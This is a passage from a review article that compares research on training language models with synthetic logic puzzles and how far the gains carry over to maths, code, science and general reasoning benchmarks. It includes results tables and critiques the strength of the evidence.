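| MATH500 | 75.2 | 80.8 | 80.0 |

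BBEH-mini is a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the successor to BIG-Bench Hard. AMC 2023 and MATH500 are maths tests.

The PC-SL-35K row best shows how much training on some puzzle types helps with others. Training on 74,354 PuzzleClone puzzles raised the score on PC-SL-35K's different puzzle types by less than six points. Xiong and colleagues also trained a model on PC-SL-35K, which reached 55.3 on the PC-SL-35K test but rose only from 16.8 to 22.0 on PuzzleClone's normal puzzles. These models therefore improved a lot on the types they practised and only a little on other types.

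Transfer is greater on SATBench, where the score rises from 51.6 to 70.0. This is a real gain, but the questions have yes-or-no answers, so the starting score is about what guessing would give.

The maths scores are less reliable. AMC 2023 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests the test has 40 questions, so the 15-point gain after supervised fine-tuning would be six more correct answers. The figures also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, supervised fine-tuning scored 56.2 on PuzzleClone's test and 65.0 on AMC 2023, ahead of reinforcement learning on both. In the later version, reinforcement learning is ahead on PuzzleClone's test. Even the untrained model's AIME 2024 score changed, from 16.7 to 13.3, which is one question out of 30.

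Helff and colleagues got a similar result with their tasks about eastbound and westbound trains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tasks in order of difficulty and kept the test rules out of the training data. On new tasks, the share solved rose from 61% to 96% at levels 1 to 5, from 10% to 56% at levels 6 to 10, from 1% to 20% at levels 11 to 15, and from 0% to 5% at the hardest levels.

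### Maths, code and science

Liu and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether logic puzzles help with other subjects. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Base on 35,000 maths problems and 9,000 coding problems, and another for the same number of steps on the same mixture plus 17,000 SynLogic puzzles.

| Test | Maths and code | Maths, code and SynLogic |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (general reasoning) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
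| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

Training on the puzzles helped a lot on the two reasoning tests. Some of this gain comes from practice, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included task types from existing benchmarks such as BBEH, though they checked that none of the generated puzzles were identical to test questions. The gains on programming, maths and science were small, between one and about two points, but still worth having, because the model that also trained on puzzles trained on fewer maths and coding problems in the same number of steps.

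A pilot with the 7-billion-parameter model had a similar result. The version trained on equal numbers of maths problems and SynLogic puzzles did about as well on maths as the version trained only on maths, and scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench.

Gains from training on SynLogic alone look larger, but they are measured from a base model, which has learned to continue text and has had little training in answering questions. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 4.5 to 19.6 on AIME 2024 and from 68.6 to 82.0 on MATH500, with no maths in the training data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the standard version trained to follow instructions, scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 82.2 on MATH500, so the SynLogic model did better on AIME and about the same on MATH500. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on SynLogic did worse than its standard counterpart on both MATH500 (71.8 against 76.4) and BBEH (8.0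 against 12.4).

Helff and colleagues found gains on all twelve general tests they list for SLR, most of them small. MMLU rose from 63.3 to 66.1, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, rose from 57.4 to 58.9. They highlight three MMLU subjects, including high school statistics, which rose from 42.6 to 59.7. Since MMLU covers 57 subjects and rose by 2.8 points overall, most subjects must have improved much less than statistics, and some may have got worse. On GPQA Diamond the model rose from 21.7 to 28.3, but random guessing among the four options would score about 25.

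### Training that made a model worse

In 2025, Marchiafava, Sen and Moua, in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, reported the opposite result. They generated statements from four letters joined by "and", "or" and "not", and paired them up as a premise and a possible conclusion. The theorem prover E searched for a proof by contradiction, and the researchers kept 10,000 pairs for which it found one. A program then put E's steps into English. They fine-tuned two instruction-following versions of Qwen2 on these proofs:

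| Test | 7 billion parameters, before | After | 1.5 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1 | 78.1 | 43.3 | 22.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected part of MMLU) | 67.5 | 67.0 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 37.9 | 36.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| ZebraLogic (grid puzzles) | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The larger model got slightly worse on everything, though part of the drop could be chance. The smaller model lost nearly half its GSM8K score. It still gave an answer about as often as before, so more of its answers were wrong.

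Marchiafava and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks need first-order logic, which is richer than the propositional logic in the training data. This can't be the whole explanation, because school maths depends more on reading and arithmetic than on either kind of logic, and even ScaleLogic's "if ... then" problems raised scores on ordinary benchmarks. The other studies also differ from theirs in the chains of thought, the variety of problems and the starting model.

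### What the chain of thought contributes

The proofs from E are correct step by step, but they mostly record how E simplified formulas. A model that imitates these proofs gets no practice in reading a question, choosing an approach or noticing a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much different kinds of reasoning text contribute. For LogicPro, a model wrote the solutions from values that a program printed. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, weighted by the number of subsets in each:

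| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,360 original exercises with their code | 42.2 | 38.5 |
| Word problems with solutions that Llama-3.1-70B wrote unaided | 49.0 | 45.1 |
| Word problems with solutions based on the printed values | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| The best of seven older synthetic logic datasets | 47.3 | 43.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the word problems and the larger model's written solutions. Showing the larger model the program's intermediate values added 2.2 points for Qwen2-7B and 1.1 for Llama3-8B. Even without those values, LogicPro did better than all seven older datasets, including RuleTaker, ProofWriter and FLD.

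The interpreter therefore seems to contribute less to these gains than the teacher. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that models learned almost as much maths from wrong solutions as from right ones.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, looked more closely at what carries over from puzzles to maths. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo3, on four kinds of grid puzzle and no maths. The model first imitated solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model, which a program had checked, and then went through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it 32 attempts at each of 100 very hard maths problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right:

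| Stage | Problems solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Before training on puzzles | 16% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual solutions | 36% |

Researchers split the model's solutions into short passages and used a classifier to label what each one did, such as calculating, checking or trying out a guess. On the hard maths problems, the original model's solutions averaged 2.8 passages, with almost no guesses or backtracking. After fine-tuning on puzzles, its solutions averaged 19.6 passages, including four of checking. The model had picked up these habits from its teacher on puzzles and used them on maths.

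Reinforcement learning doubled the length of the longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking, but it cut the number of guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The researchers therefore gave extra reward to correct solutions that the model would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning. This brought back much of the guessing and backtracking, and the model solved seven more problems.

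Maniparambil and colleagues argue that a test with one attempt per question can't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or only become more reliable on those it could already sometimes solve. That criticism also applies to most of the benchmark scores in this section. However, a model trained with their method isn't very useful if it needs 32 attempts and nothing can pick out the right one, and the gain from the bonus was modest when the model had only one attempt.

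SLR is the main evidence that a model can improve without reasoning text in its training examples. Those examples contained only the final rule, and the model improved on other tests. Most of those gains were small, and ProtoReasoning's version without a chain of thought gained only 1.1 points.

### How much does variety matter?

Marchiafava and colleagues' proofs were all of one kind and used the same four letters, while SynLogic has 35 types of task and PuzzleClone has 86 seed designs. Training on PuzzleClone transferred only weakly to other types of puzzle, which suggests that even 86 designs leave a lot uncovered.

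Jiang and colleagues varied the size of LogicPro in three ways. Scores rose steadily when they sampled more problems from the whole collection. When they kept all 2,360 exercises and added more test inputs for each, scores stopped rising at about 80% of the inputs and then fell. They conclude that further progress would need more exercises and better inputs. However, scores went up and down as they increased the share of exercises from 30% to 100%.

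Adding LogicPro to a mixture of all seven older datasets also raised the average, from 47.1 to 52.3 for Qwen2-7B and from 47.6 to 51.2 for Llama3-8B. This suggests that models learn something from word problems based on programming exercises that they don't learn from the older logic datasets. Similarly, Juran and colleagues found that combining problem types helped more than depth did.

However, training doesn't always need a wide variety of problems. Maniparambil and colleagues used only four kinds of puzzle, and the gains still carried over to maths. Their training examples had very long chains of thought with frequent checking, which may have made up for the narrow range of problems.

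The bad result with propositional proofs could also be because Marchiafava et al. fine-tuned on the proofs alone. Jiang et al. and He et al. mixed their logic problems with at least 100,000 general examples, which helps a model keep its existing abilities. But Helff et al. trained only on their train tasks and their model improved, so training on one kind of data does not always harm a model.

### The size and age of the starting model

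Weaker models have more to gain. These are the AIME 2024 results from the studies above, in order of the starting score:

| Model and training | Before or without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base, SynLogic alone | 4.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning on PuzzleClone | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base, SynLogic added to maths and code | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| ByteDance's 150-billion-parameter model, ProtoReasoning | 72.0 | 73.0 |

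Logic problems add about a point once a model has trained on plenty of maths. Sun and Meel's SAT-RL model gained a similar amount on AIME 2025 from an even higher starting score. The studies differ in too many ways to draw a general rule from the table. But the pattern makes sense if puzzles mainly teach a model to reason at length and check its work, because a model that already does this has less to learn from them.

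Newer models also do well on these puzzles without special training. Qwen3-8B scored 65.5 on PuzzleClone's test, almost the same as the 66.0 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached after reinforcement learning on 74,354 PuzzleClone puzzles. GPT-5 scored 88.7. Qwen3-8B has less room to improve on this test than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had, and the published experiments do not show how much the training would raise its score.

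Model size also affects which tasks a model can learn. Liu and colleagues found that eight of their 35 task types were too hard for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on them stayed at zero after training, even at lower difficulty, so they removed those types from its training set. The 32-billion-parameter model made steady progress on the full set.

Training on LogicPro also helped larger models, though by less. LogicPro's advantage over the best older dataset was 3.9 points for Qwen2-7B and 3.2 for Qwen2-72B, and 2.5 points for Llama3-8B and 1.6 for Llama3-70B. On FOLIO, three of the four models did better with at least one older dataset than with LogicPro. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because some of those datasets use first-order logic, as FOLIO does.

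Small models may be easier to damage. Training on Marchiafava and colleagues' proofs lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 21 points, but the 7-billion-parameter model's by only two.

### Adding symbolic data to pretraining

All of these experiments train an existing model. Lacombe and colleagues also mixed Reasoning Core problems into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They argue that later training often strengthens abilities the model already has, so it may have to learn new reasoning skills earlier.

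The researchers trained 56-million-parameter models from scratch on 0.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, either web pages or synthetic text, and added 0 to 0.5 billion tokens of symbolic problems. In another set of runs, they continued training an existing 68-million-parameter model on instructions. Where the solvers could provide worked steps, half of the examples included them.

Lacombe and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy because models this small rarely answer questions correctly. Loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the correct answer. Adding symbolic tokens to ordinary text lowered loss on PlatinumBench, a collection of 15 reasoning tasks, for all three kinds of ordinary text. The best mixture had one symbolic token for every two ordinary ones. The models also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

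The mixed runs had more training data in total, and Lacombe and colleagues did not compare them with runs that added the same amount of ordinary text. They reply that programs can produce symbolic data at almost no cost. That is a fair reason to use it, but it doesn't show that symbolic data is better than more text. They also caution that the results may not hold for larger models. They did not try reinforcement learning on Reasoning Core because they expected a small experiment to underestimate what models can learn from such varied problems.

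### Use in large models

Some developers of large models train on puzzles whose answers a program can check, but the public descriptions are short. He et al. mention that Seed-Thinking-v1.5, an earlier ByteDance model, was trained on logic puzzles as well as maths, but give no quantity.

The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token. Its developers collected reinforcement learning problems from open datasets and competition archives. They also created arithmetic problems with numbers of 11 to 13 digits, extra test cases for coding problems, and environments for puzzles and for following instructions. They removed problems that were defective, too easy, or without a unique final answer. Each training batch mixed subjects in fixed proportions. The section on data curation does not specify those proportions,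 the number of puzzles, or whether an interpreter produced the answers.

Several of the studies above also come from companies that develop models. He works at ByteDance, and most of the researchers behind SynLogic work at MiniMax. This shows that the companies are interested in the method, but not how much of this data they used to train their released models. The experiment in this section closest to a developer's full training mixture is the SynLogic run with maths and code, in which puzzles made up 28% of the problems.
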